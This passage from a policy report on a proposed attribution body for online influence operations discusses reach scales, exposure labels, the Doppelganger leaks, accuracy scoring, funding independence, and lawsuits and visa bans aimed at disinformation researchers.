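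The categories in Nimmo's scale describe where messages travelled, not how many people saw them, so a tiny operation can reach Category Five if one celebrity carelessly repeats its message. They are an even weaker guide to persuasion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing changes in behaviour with what would probably have happened otherwise. By that standard, Nimmo's scale measures a step towards an effect. The scale therefore suits a body whose mandate covers reach but excludes effects on opinion, provided the body never calls the category "impact". Category Six needs special care because its definition uses the word "triggers", which makes a causal claim. If a council's minutes quote an operation's posts, for example, the body could report that, but not that the posts decided the council's vote.

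A body can also distort a campaign's rating by publishing its findings. If newspapers cover a campaign only because investigators exposed it, that coverage shouldn't move the campaign to Category Four. The rating should reflect only what happened before publication.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises Nimmo's scale for missing AI-enabled operations that don't seek wide exposure, such as personas that slowly build relationships inside a community. It quotes Anthropic, which reached the same conclusion after disrupting a commercial influence service in 2025. Thirty fake neighbours who spend a year befriending members of a tenants' group would rate Category One, yet they might matter more than a slogan that thousands of people scroll past. For such cases, the attribution report should also state how long the accounts were active and how many real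 people they conversed with. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* presents the organisation's own index as a complement to Nimmo's scale, but that index rates individual hoaxes, so an attribution body couldn't use it without first ruling that a claim was a hoax.

### Whether exposure changes anything

Telling people who is behind a message can change how they react to it, if they notice. *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* describes an experiment with 1,483 Americans just before the 2020 election. Participants saw a political meme that suited their party, with no alert, an alert that it came from a "foreign government" account, or one that said "Russian government". Among Twitter users, the Russian alert cut the probability of calling the claim truthful by 23.2% for Democrats and 8.3% for Republicans. Neither alert had a significant effect on Republicans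 who used Facebook. Twitter users also said they would be less likely to like or retweet the meme, while Facebook users' willingness to share it did not change.

Those alerts had a prominent warning symbol. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* tested 2,555 people's responses to the small grey tags that Twitter actually used in 2022. The tags made no measurable difference to average belief in false tweets, which was 1.92 on a four-point scale without a tag and 1.96 with one, and they didn't reduce trust in the outlet. Depending on the country named, only 15% to 31% of participants correctly remembered the tag. A fact-check label lowered belief to 1.73, making it the most effective label in the study, but an institution that has promised not to check facts can't supply one.

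Labels on real posts may do better at slowing their spread. Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement* reports that after Facebook labelled posts from state-controlled media, shares of them fell by 34% and likes by 46%. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the drop. All these labels also concern governments, so a label such as "a local consultancy ran this account" may not have the same effect.

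Exposure can harm the public too. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks found that revelations of foreign meddling divided Americans by party and could lower their faith in democracy. The tone of a report also matters. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* describes an experiment in which 1,790 Americans read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced one or nothing. The alarmist article made people more worried, less satisfied with the state of democracy and more willing to support heavy restrictions on online speech. The balanced article, which cited much of the same research but added evidence of disinformation's limited reach, made them less worried. The effects were small, but participants read at most one short article.

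### What exposure did to Doppelganger

The best evidence on how exposure affects operators comes from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022 and imitated the websites of established newspapers. The Social Design Agency (SDA) was one of the firms behind it. Researchers exposed the campaign repeatedly, and in July 2023 the EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations over it. A year later, EU DisinfoLab (2024) judged that defenders had been able to "wound but not kill" the operation. It also noted that each exposure takes staff time, incurs legal fees and may put researchers at risk.

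After the SDA's files leaked, Pamment and Tsurtsumia studied more than 3,000 of them in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025). They concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and found that the firm had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who also saw leaked material, told Lawfare that the campaign's biggest boost came from "the West's own anxious coverage".

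The 2026 leak that Laine and colleagues obtained fits this account. An internal report on an operation that left severed pig heads outside Paris mosques ends with a long list of news articles about it. In another file, the firm claims that a false story about the Ukrainian president got 86 million views. That figure may be inflated, since the firm had reason to impress its funders, but the files show that it presented press coverage as success. They also show that exposure caused the firm some problems. After the first leak, a Kremlin official demanded to know why staff had taken notes at closed meetings, and the firm later disconnected microphones and webcams, but it kept working through 2025.

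The body should still publish its findings, because the council needs to know which residents are real, but it should keep the reports dull. It should leave out the campaign's slogans and images where it can, and never repeat an operator's own audience figures as fact. If the campaign reached few people, the body should state that in the first paragraph. Category One cases could go into a quarterly list without a press release, which would put them on the record without giving the operator a headline to show a client.

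### Regulators, platforms and courts

EU DisinfoLab notes that the EU's 2023 sanctions followed reports by VIGINUM and Meta. Schroeder and colleagues foresee roughly this use for verified incident reports. Separating evidence from penalties is only meaningful if whoever decides on a penalty investigates independently. A regulator can use the report as grounds to demand bank records or login data that the nodes never saw. A platform can check the listed accounts against its own logs before removing them. A court can hear an analyst explain the method, let the accused question it, and then apply its own standard of proof.

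Private contact with officials before publication makes it hard to know whose accusation a report really is, as Eichensehr found with security companies. The network should therefore bind itself to a few rules:

- Governments, platforms and regulators receive a report when the public does. Only parties named in it see the relevant passages earlier.
- Staff may contact a platform or regulator during a case to have evidence preserved or to prevent immediate danger to a person.
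- A public register lists every such contact, with the date and purpose. Sensitive entries can wait until the report is out.
- Staff answer questions about evidence but never recommend a sanction, a takedown or a prosecution.
- The body asks everyone who acts on a report to disclose what their own records showed, including anything that contradicts it.

### Scoring findings when the truth comes late

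That last rule would also give attribution groups a way to find out whether they were right, which they usually lack. Other evidence of accuracy comes from leaks, trials and platform disclosures, often years later, and each source has its own bias. A leaked file may be forged or exaggerated, and an indictment is only an accusation. Confirmation can also be circular. If a government sanctions a firm because of the body's report, the sanction isn't evidence that the report was right.

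People outside the network should judge whether each old finding was right, using the test written into the report. They should score each level of attribution separately, because a report can be right about a common operator and wrong about the sponsor. Findings that nobody can yet check should be marked "unresolved", and the body should publish how many findings were right, wrong and unresolved. Otherwise it could claim a good record based only on the few famous cases that reached a court.

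To help measure accuracy, an examiner could mix real referrals with a few invented case files whose correct answers are already known. Some of the invented files would contain a simulated campaign, and others a genuine movement that merely looks suspicious. Invented cases are probably easier than real ones, so the examiner would need to score them separately.

Suppose the answers are eventually known for 50 findings that the body issued at 90% confidence, and 38 of them held up. If the stated confidence was right and the findings are independent, the expected number and the standard deviation are:

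expected = 50 × 0.9 = 45

standard deviation = √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.12

The shortfall of seven findings is 7 / 2.12 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations. A body whose 90% findings were right 90% of the time would do this badly only about once in 300 such sets, so this body is overconfident. Its actual success rate was 76%, with a plausible range of roughly 63% to 86%, so it should label comparable findings "probable" until its methods improve. Under the scale proposed earlier, it could then no longer publish a finding of a common operator on evidence of that strength.

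The calculation is weaker evidence against the body if the mistakes are related. If one faulty detector caused all twelve failures, the body repeated a single error, and it should reopen every case in which it used that detector. Small samples are also weak evidence. With only ten findings at 90%, a perfectly calibrated body would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

A body's stated probabilities can match how often it is right even if it gives vague, middling answers to everything. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each finding and its outcome, counted as 1 if the finding was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If a body states 50 findings at 90% and 38 are right, it scores (38 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81) / 50, or about 0.20. If it had said 76% each time, it would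 have scored about 0.18. A body that could tell its strong cases from its weak ones, and set its probabilities accordingly, would do better still.

### A public correction log

Each change to a published report should get a permanent entry, and the older versions should stay online. An invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Water vote, version 1.1 |
| Change | Six accounts removed from the list, which now has 1,094 |
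| Reason | Six residents proved that the accounts were theirs |
| Who found the error | The residents, through the private reply channel |
| Effect on the finding | None; confidence unchanged |
| Who has been told | The council, the platforms, the regulator and every newsroom that received the original |

The body should call a change to a published finding a correction if it leaves the confidence level and the named operator unchanged, and a revision if it alters either. It should retract a finding that no longer meets the publication threshold and announce the retraction as prominently as it announced the finding. If a regulator has already acted on the report, the body should write to the regulator the same day.

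Citizen Lab's correction to its Catalan spyware report explained what caused the error and stated which conclusions were unaffected. Earlier analyses of Doppelganger needed a revised judgement, which Pamment and Tsurtsumia published separately. Someone who finds only one of those earlier, more alarming analyses may never learn of the revision.

It would help if an attribution body organised its log by operation as well as by report. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* collects findings from many groups in one timeline and covers other operations that the same firms allegedly ran. An attribution body could keep a similar page for each operation, link every old report to it, and add outside research that contradicts its own findings.

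## Paying for the work and staying independent

A correction log is useful only if someone still maintains it years later, when a leak or a trial shows whether an old finding was right. The attribution body therefore needs long-term funding, but many potential funders might later be the subject of a case. A funder can usually influence the body's work without demanding a different finding, by paying for some kinds of case and not others, controlling the data that an analysis depends on, or letting a grant lapse before an election.

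### What each funder can influence

The citizen-media network Global Voices recognises in its *Fundraising Ethics* that "every form of funding is also a form of dependency". The dependency differs by funding source.

A government can stop funding an institution once a report embarrasses its own party. The Committee to Protect Journalists refuses money from any individual government under its *Gift Acceptance Policy 2024* (2024). It accepts support from multilateral bodies such as the Council of Europe, provided they operate independently and the money is for general operating costs.

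EU funding doesn't depend on a single national government, but applicants have to promise particular work in advance. In April 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that some work programmes, which environmental NGOs had themselves submitted for its grants, included specific advocacy and "undue lobbying activities". An attribution body could make a similar mistake by promising ten reports on Russian campaigns, which would leave it little time to investigate a domestic campaign.

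Foundations usually have less to lose from a particular finding, but they have favourite subjects. A body that received only grants tied to specific projects would investigate whatever interested foundations that year. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), the scientists' panel, has received both tied and untied grants. A $750,000 Knight Foundation grant supports a new panel on digital literacy, a group of policy fellows and a global summit (IPIE, 2024). Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists a $700,000 grant for the three years to March 2027, with no project specified.

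Opponents can also attack an institution over its donors' other grants. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Deep-Pocketed Donors Bankroll Global Panel Cracking Down On ‘Misinformation’* listed left-wing causes that the IPIE's donors had supported. The IPIE replied that its funding sources don't influence its work. The article didn't identify any IPIE conclusion that a donor had changed, but a reader who distrusts a donor such as the Ford Foundation can't easily check the IPIE's reply.

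A large member can threaten to leave and take its fees with it, so money from inside the network is not necessarily safer than money from outside. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO in 2011, after the other members admitted Palestine, and the organisation lost about 22% of its regular budget. If one rich university paid a quarter of an attribution network's fees, the other members might hesitate to outvote it.

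Companies that run platforms or AI models have the most direct interest. Microsoft paid for the RAND plan, which gave technology firms a place in the consortium. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found that 49% had an author with such a tie through funding, employment or joint work, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the article.

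The ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and rarer in research on how the platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers whose interests companies already liked. Either would distort an attribution body's caseload. For example, a platform could pay for investigations of foreign troll farms but never fund a study of how much advertising revenue fake accounts bring in.

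### Meta's 2020 election studies

A partnership between Meta and outside academics shows that a company can keep some control over research even when the researchers refuse its money. The partners studied how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the 2020 US election. In some experiments, participants stopped using the platforms or saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order an algorithm chose. The first four of 17 planned papers appeared in July 2023.

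Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no payment. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who co-chaired their group, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". They also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and described what he saw in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

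Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran an analysis. They made the final decisions on design, methods and interpretation, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it wouldn't let them invent new features to test.

One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. The observer couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

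Meta also guided the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told the observer they expected these to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason for that order. But the first headlines suggested Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation, and Meta's Nick Clegg presented the results in much the same way. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, the academics disagreed with his account.

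The observer judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future research. The researchers said they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) likewise says they had "full operational and intellectual independence". Neither statement refutes the observer's objection, which was about what the academics could ask and see. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that some people involved also warned against repeating the model, though they praised the access.

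It later emerged that Facebook had also made significant changes to its algorithm during the study period (Heiss and Freiling, 2026, *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*). These changes may have reduced polarising content, and the researchers acknowledged that the changes could have affected their results.

Platforms can also supply bad data by accident. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes an earlier partnership, Social Science One, in which Facebook gave at least 110 researchers a dataset that left out almost half of its American users.

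An attribution body that refuses a platform's money could still depend on the platform for its evidence and timetable. In the water vote, a platform might send records on a foreign firm's accounts within days but take months to send those of a large advertiser. The body should log every data request and the date of each answer, so outsiders can spot such a pattern.

### The American cuts of 2025

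Government money can disappear quickly, as two decisions in April 2025 show. On 16 April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation. Two days later, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US university research, cancelled hundreds of grants.

The State Department office succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which had a $61 million budget, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The centre shut in December 2024, under President Biden, because Congress didn't extend its mandate. Rubio said its successor had cost "more than $50 million per year" and had spent millions censoring Americans (Fox News' *Rubio announces closure of State Department effort*). ASIS International (2025) notes that he gave no evidence for the censorship charge. The department had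 dismissed roughly 80 contractors in March and ended nearly all the related contracts. It then put the remaining staff of about 40 on paid leave.

The NSF stopped prioritising research on misinformation on the grounds that it could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens", as quoted in The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said the NSF had cancelled 402 grants worth $233 million. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) puts the total at about $328 million. Both figures include many grants for science education and diversity, so neither measures the loss to misinformation research.

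The size of even a single terminated grant can overstate the money lost. The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025) describes an MIT project on why people accept or reject misinformation, with $881,188 committed to it. The project had started in 2021 and had only ten weeks left, so MIT had probably spent most of the money. The termination did more damage to whatever the researchers had hoped to do next. They also had fewer places to take such work, since the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost most of its staff the year before.

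Election observers also lost money. In March 2025 Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, which had been a major funder of observer groups such as NDI. That figure covers all kinds of aid, so it doesn't show how much observer groups lost.

In January 2026 the US government also announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including International IDEA, which supports elections and democracy, and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki. A new attribution body can't rely on American federal money. It might lose a grant even if it doesn't judge what is true, because the NSF chose which grants to cancel by their subject rather than the quality of the work.

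### How long a reserve lasts

A reserve gives a body time to replace a funder who leaves. If its other income stays the same, it can keep its full staff for:

months = 12 × reserve / (yearly budget × share of budget lost)

Suppose the body spends €4 million a year, has €2 million in reserve, and loses a funder who pays 60% of the budget:

12 × 2 / (4 × 0.6) = 10 months

If no funder may pay more than 20%, the same reserve lasts three times as long after one leaves:

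12 × 2 / (4 × 0.2) = 30 months

Ten months might not be enough to apply for a new grant and receive the money. Thirty months should allow the body to finish its open cases and look for replacement funding without having to accept the first offer regardless of its conditions.

The second result assumes that only one funder leaves. If a science agency, an aid ministry and a state broadcaster each pay 20% and all answer to the same government, a change of government could remove 60% at once, and the reserve would again last ten months. The cap should therefore apply to the combined share of connected funders. The body must also be free to spend the reserve on anything, since a grant for a digital literacy summit can't pay an investigator's salary.

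A strict cap on each donor's share of funding can greatly reduce a body's budget. Suppose one donor offers €2.4 million a year and four others give €400,000 each. To keep every share at or below 20%, the body could accept only €400,000 from the large donor, which would cut its budget from €4 million to €2 million. A new body will often begin with a single donor, so it could phase the cap in over three years and publish that donor's share each year.

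### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20% per funder | Dependence on one donor | Part of any large gift, and the work of managing at least five funders |
| Endowment | Pressure when grants come up for renewal | €100 million to provide €4 million a year at 4% |
| Pooled fund with a separate board | Donors' influence over particular cases | A second organisation; if it keeps 10%, donors must give €4.44 million for the body to receive €4 million |
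| Levy on companies | Companies' power to choose projects or stop paying | New legislation and probably lawsuits |
| Published contracts | Hidden conditions | Staff time, and donors who want secrecy |
| Ban on industry money | Companies' financial leverage | Lost income and, if it covers staff, lost expertise |

Most new institutions could not raise a full endowment. A smaller one of €25 million would provide €1 million a year at the same rate, which could pay for the evidence store, the correction log and a few staff after all grants had ended. The trustees would have to choose its investments carefully, because an ordinary global share fund owns stakes in Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company.

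The International Fund for Public Interest Media is a pooled fund. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *International Fund for Public Interest Media*, 17 governments, philanthropies and companies have contributed to it, and it has its own board, whose co-chairs come from journalism. An attribution fund could work similarly, although pooling wouldn't stop donors from leaving together. Its board should award money for several years at a time and have no say over individual cases.

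A levy would remove much of the choice companies have now. The nearest model is the yearly fee the EU charges the largest platforms and search engines to cover the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fee can't exceed 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

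That money pays for supervision, not outside investigators. But raising €4 million from about 25 services would take an average of only €160,000 each. Heiss and Freiling propose independent agencies that would collect platforms' money and decide which research to fund. A company then couldn't pick projects or withdraw its share after an awkward report, although it could still lobby for a lower rate. Politicians could also use the rate as leverage, so the law should fix it for at least five years.

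Publishing contracts is the cheapest of these safeguards. The body should publish the whole contract, not just the donor's name, because any conditions on subject or timing appear only in the text. But the body can't rely on what people choose to declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties to industry in 42% of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests. An outside auditor should compare each node's declarations with grant databases and staff CVs.

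Bans on industry money need equally clear wording. The IPIE's founders wanted no direct ties to industry, and the largest funders it names are all foundations. But the IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability* mentions a funding policy but doesn't state a ban on company money, so it doesn't establish that the IPIE would have to refuse a gift from Google. Under its *Terms of Engagement with Technology Companies*, IFES, an organisation that supports elections, is willing in principle to accept such money, but accounts for it separately and requires its executives to approve and oversee the relationship. Separate accounts show where the money went, but they don't reduce the organisation's reluctance to lose it.

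An attribution body should extend IFES's ban on money from possible suspects to all platforms and AI developers, because it will regularly have to assess their conduct. Extending the ban to everyone who works for a node would be much harder. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study had a tie to industry, but nearly all of those with six or more papers in the journals studied did. A lifetime ban would therefore exclude many of the most experienced people. It would be more practical to keep analysts off any case that involves a company they worked with or took money from in the past five years, the period for which *Science* asks authors to disclose such ties.

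Refusing company money is easier for rich institutions. The academics in the Meta project could pay for their own research assistants and even a PR firm. Their observer doubted that researchers in many other countries could afford this. If the network bans industry money, it should fund its poorer nodes from the common budget, or only wealthy universities can follow the rule.

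## Preparing for legal and political attack

The network's common budget also has to pay for lawyers, because people exposed by a report may sue and politicians whose supporters it embarrasses may investigate. The Election Integrity Partnership, an American research project on rumours about the 2020 election, was both sued and investigated. A judge dismissed the main lawsuit against it in July 2026, two years after one of the university centres behind it wound down.

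### From tracking rumours to answering subpoenas

The Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington led the partnership. According to GeekWire, the other members were the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Graphika, a firm that analyses social media.

*Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the work ran. DiResta was the Stanford observatory's research director and later a defendant, so this is one side's account. Analysts, most of them undergraduates, looked for viral rumours about voting, such as claims of ballots in dumpsters, and opened a case file, called a "ticket", for each. Outsiders could send tips, and the partnership invited both main parties to do so. If a post seemed to significantly break a platform's election rules, analysts sometimes sent the ticket to the platform, which decided what to do.

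DiResta says platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time and "overwhelmingly" added labels when they did act. The partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), supports the first claim better than the second. Platforms acted on 35% of the web addresses the partnership reported, labelling 21% and removing 13%, so more than a third of the actions were removals. According to DiResta, nearly everything removed was a threat of violence, an attempt to steal passwords or a fake official account.

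In late 2022 Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official, began to claim that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. The researchers had arrived at that figure after the election by counting tweets about the most viral rumours. An attribution body should state, next to any large count of posts, what it did about them. For example, "We counted these posts and reported none of them" is harder to misquote than a bare number.

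A House subcommittee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023 on the theory that the Stanford Internet Observatory's research was itself "the censorship of disfavored speech", according to the D.C. federal district court in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026). That May, America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, sued members of the Election Integrity Partnership on behalf of Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana health campaigner. Michigan Public (2024) reported that lawsuits and document requests had cost the researchers' institutions millions of dollars in legal fees, and that the partnership had announced it wouldn't work on future elections.

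By June 2024 the observatory's founding director had left, Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, and other members of the eight-person team had been told to look for new jobs, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Stanford disputed that the observatory was closing. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, posted "Free speech wins again!" (Jackson 2024, *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*). The University of Washington's centre faced many of the same attacks but kept about 20 researchers working on the subject, which is a good reason not to put a whole network in one university.

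### Whether the research was a route to censorship

The critics' strongest argument rests on the First Amendment, not on the figure of 22 million. The amendment bars the US government from suppressing lawful opinions, and officials can't avoid that limit by getting a private group to do it for them. In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published an email from July 2020 in which an Atlantic Council researcher wrote that the partnership had been set up "at the request of DHS/CISA", the federal cybersecurity agency. Election officials could send the partnership posts that worried them. Most of the people who wrote those posts were Americans, and nobody told them their posts had been reported. A company that fears regulation might also take a report more seriously if it comes from a group close to officials.

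Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri* denies that the university's Internet Observatory or its projects ever censored speech or called for censorship. In Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack*, Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that researchers also have First Amendment rights, including the right to tell platforms about disinformation and press them to act.

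The lawsuit made it possible to check the accusation against documents. In *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory*, America First Legal celebrated a ruling that let the plaintiffs demand the defendants' records. DiResta reports that, in those records, Hines's content appeared in a single ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope, and The Gateway Pundit's appeared in 19. In one of those 19, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the researchers reported it.

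Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He wrote that the records had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the projects had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. His finding carries more weight because in 2023, in a related case, he had suggested that the plaintiffs' allegations might describe the worst attack on free speech in American history. But he ruled on jurisdiction, and the evidence concerned two plaintiffs, so the decision doesn't settle whether platforms removed anyone else's lawful posts after a report.

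The evidence now strongly suggests that there was no censorship scheme. But the critics had a reasonable complaint about secrecy. The partnership took tips from officials and reported posts privately to companies, so outsiders couldn't see who had asked for what.

An attribution body that judges behaviour rather than content would avoid only some of this trouble. Facebook cited its policy on "Inauthentic Behavior" when it restricted Hines's group, and she still sued over censorship.

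### Murthy v. Missouri

The related case began in 2022, when Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals, including Hines and Hoft, sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts. Judge Doughty ordered much of the government to stop, and an appeals court narrowed his order.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed it 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. For an order about future conduct, they also had to show a substantial risk of being censored again. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, explains that the majority could not trace most of the moderation decisions to anything the government had said. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement. The majority also called many of Doughty's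 factual findings "clearly erroneous".

The court did not decide whether officials had broken the First Amendment, or where persuasion becomes coercion in dealings like these. The three dissenters thought Hines had standing and that officials had probably gone too far. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. How that principle applies to platforms is still unclear.

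The litigation ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. By then the defendant was the Trump administration, which shared much of the plaintiffs' view of its predecessor's conduct. For ten years, the decree bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA from threatening five platforms to suppress the plaintiffs' own speech. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false. Missouri Attorney General Catherine Hanaway said the decree ended "the biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history", but under its own terms, the decree is not evidence of the allegations. The Brownstone Institute, which was on the plaintiffs' side of the argument, called the decree's concessions "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

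A second decree, from April 2026, matters more for anyone who takes American government money. The conservative outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist had sued the State Department for supporting NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two organisations that also rated news sites. NewsGuard said none of that money had paid for its ratings. The plaintiffs answered that supporting one part of an organisation's work made the government responsible for the rest, and no court ruled on this. The decree bars the State Department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech, but still lets it support tools that establish the provenance of foreign governments' content. Work on a foreign campaign might fit within that exception, but work on the water vote would not if a local consultancy was behind it.

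### Lawsuits by platforms

X has sued two organisations that criticised it. The first was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches hate speech and misinformation. In July 2023 X accused it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also claimed that the group had broken X's terms by scraping posts, which an attribution body would often have to do. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

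X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, in Texas in November 2023 after it reported that advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, and the judge refused to dismiss the case. X also sued in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters won an order in California against those foreign suits, but an appeals court overturned it in December 2025 because the organisation had waited too long to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars.

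Where the lawsuit was filed made a large difference. California has a law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits filed to silence critics, and it helped CCDH get its case dismissed early. Texas has a similar law, but federal courts there don't apply it. A 2024 EU directive lets judges quickly dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border SLAPPs and make the claimant pay the costs. It also lets EU courts refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU. The network should therefore publish through a legal entity in a country with strong protection, although someone could still sue a node in the country where that node is based.

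### The American visa bans

Governments can also act against researchers personally. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit" in censoring Americans. That December the State Department instructed consular officers in an internal cable to check some visa applicants' careers for work on misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation.

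The EU's fine on X came the same month, and Boasberg describes it as the catalyst for what followed. On 23 December Rubio barred five people from the United States:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, for a 2024 letter warning X's owner, Elon Musk, about penalties under European law
- Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH, for its research and its campaigns aimed at advertisers
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, for its ratings of news sites
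- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse

The Express Tribune reported that European governments protested. Ahmed was the most exposed because he is a permanent resident of the United States with an American wife and child. A judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

Researchers won a broader ruling on 14 July 2026. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, had challenged the whole policy. It told the court that foreign members had narrowed their research and avoided conferences. It also said it had stopped holding events in the United States and was planning an extra summit at considerable cost. Boasberg found that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint and suspended it while the case continues. He did not rule on any individual's ban. He later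 granted part of the coalition's request to clarify the order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's suit against his deportation on 8 September. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept his protection from detention in place for five business days so that he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it (Sarah K, 2026, *We will not be silenced*). Eleven days before the dismissal, a judge in California ruled in a case about student activists that the laws Rubio used to deport immigrants for their speech were unconstitutional (The Stanford Daily, 2026, *Stanford Daily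 wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration*). With courts this divided, a foreign analyst can't safely assume that a favourable ruling will protect her at the border.

### Pressure from other governments

Russia labelled Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in 2021 and an "undesirable organisation" in 2022, so people in Russia who help it risk prosecution. An attribution body that investigates Russian campaigns should expect the same treatment and plan how to protect its sources there.

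Georgia's 2024 law required organisations with more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". This requirement conflicts with paying poorer nodes from a common budget. A group in Tbilisi that raised €100,000 locally and received €30,000 from the network would get 23% of its income from abroad. Since April 2025 foreign donors have also needed the government's consent for grants to Georgian organisations.

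Hungary's parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office in December 2023. Six months later, the office opened investigations into the local branch of Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, and the investigative news site Átlátszó. It could not fine them, but it could publish accusations. Other governments stop critics from leaving or entering their own countries, as *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026) describes.

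### Whether neutral rules catch one side more often

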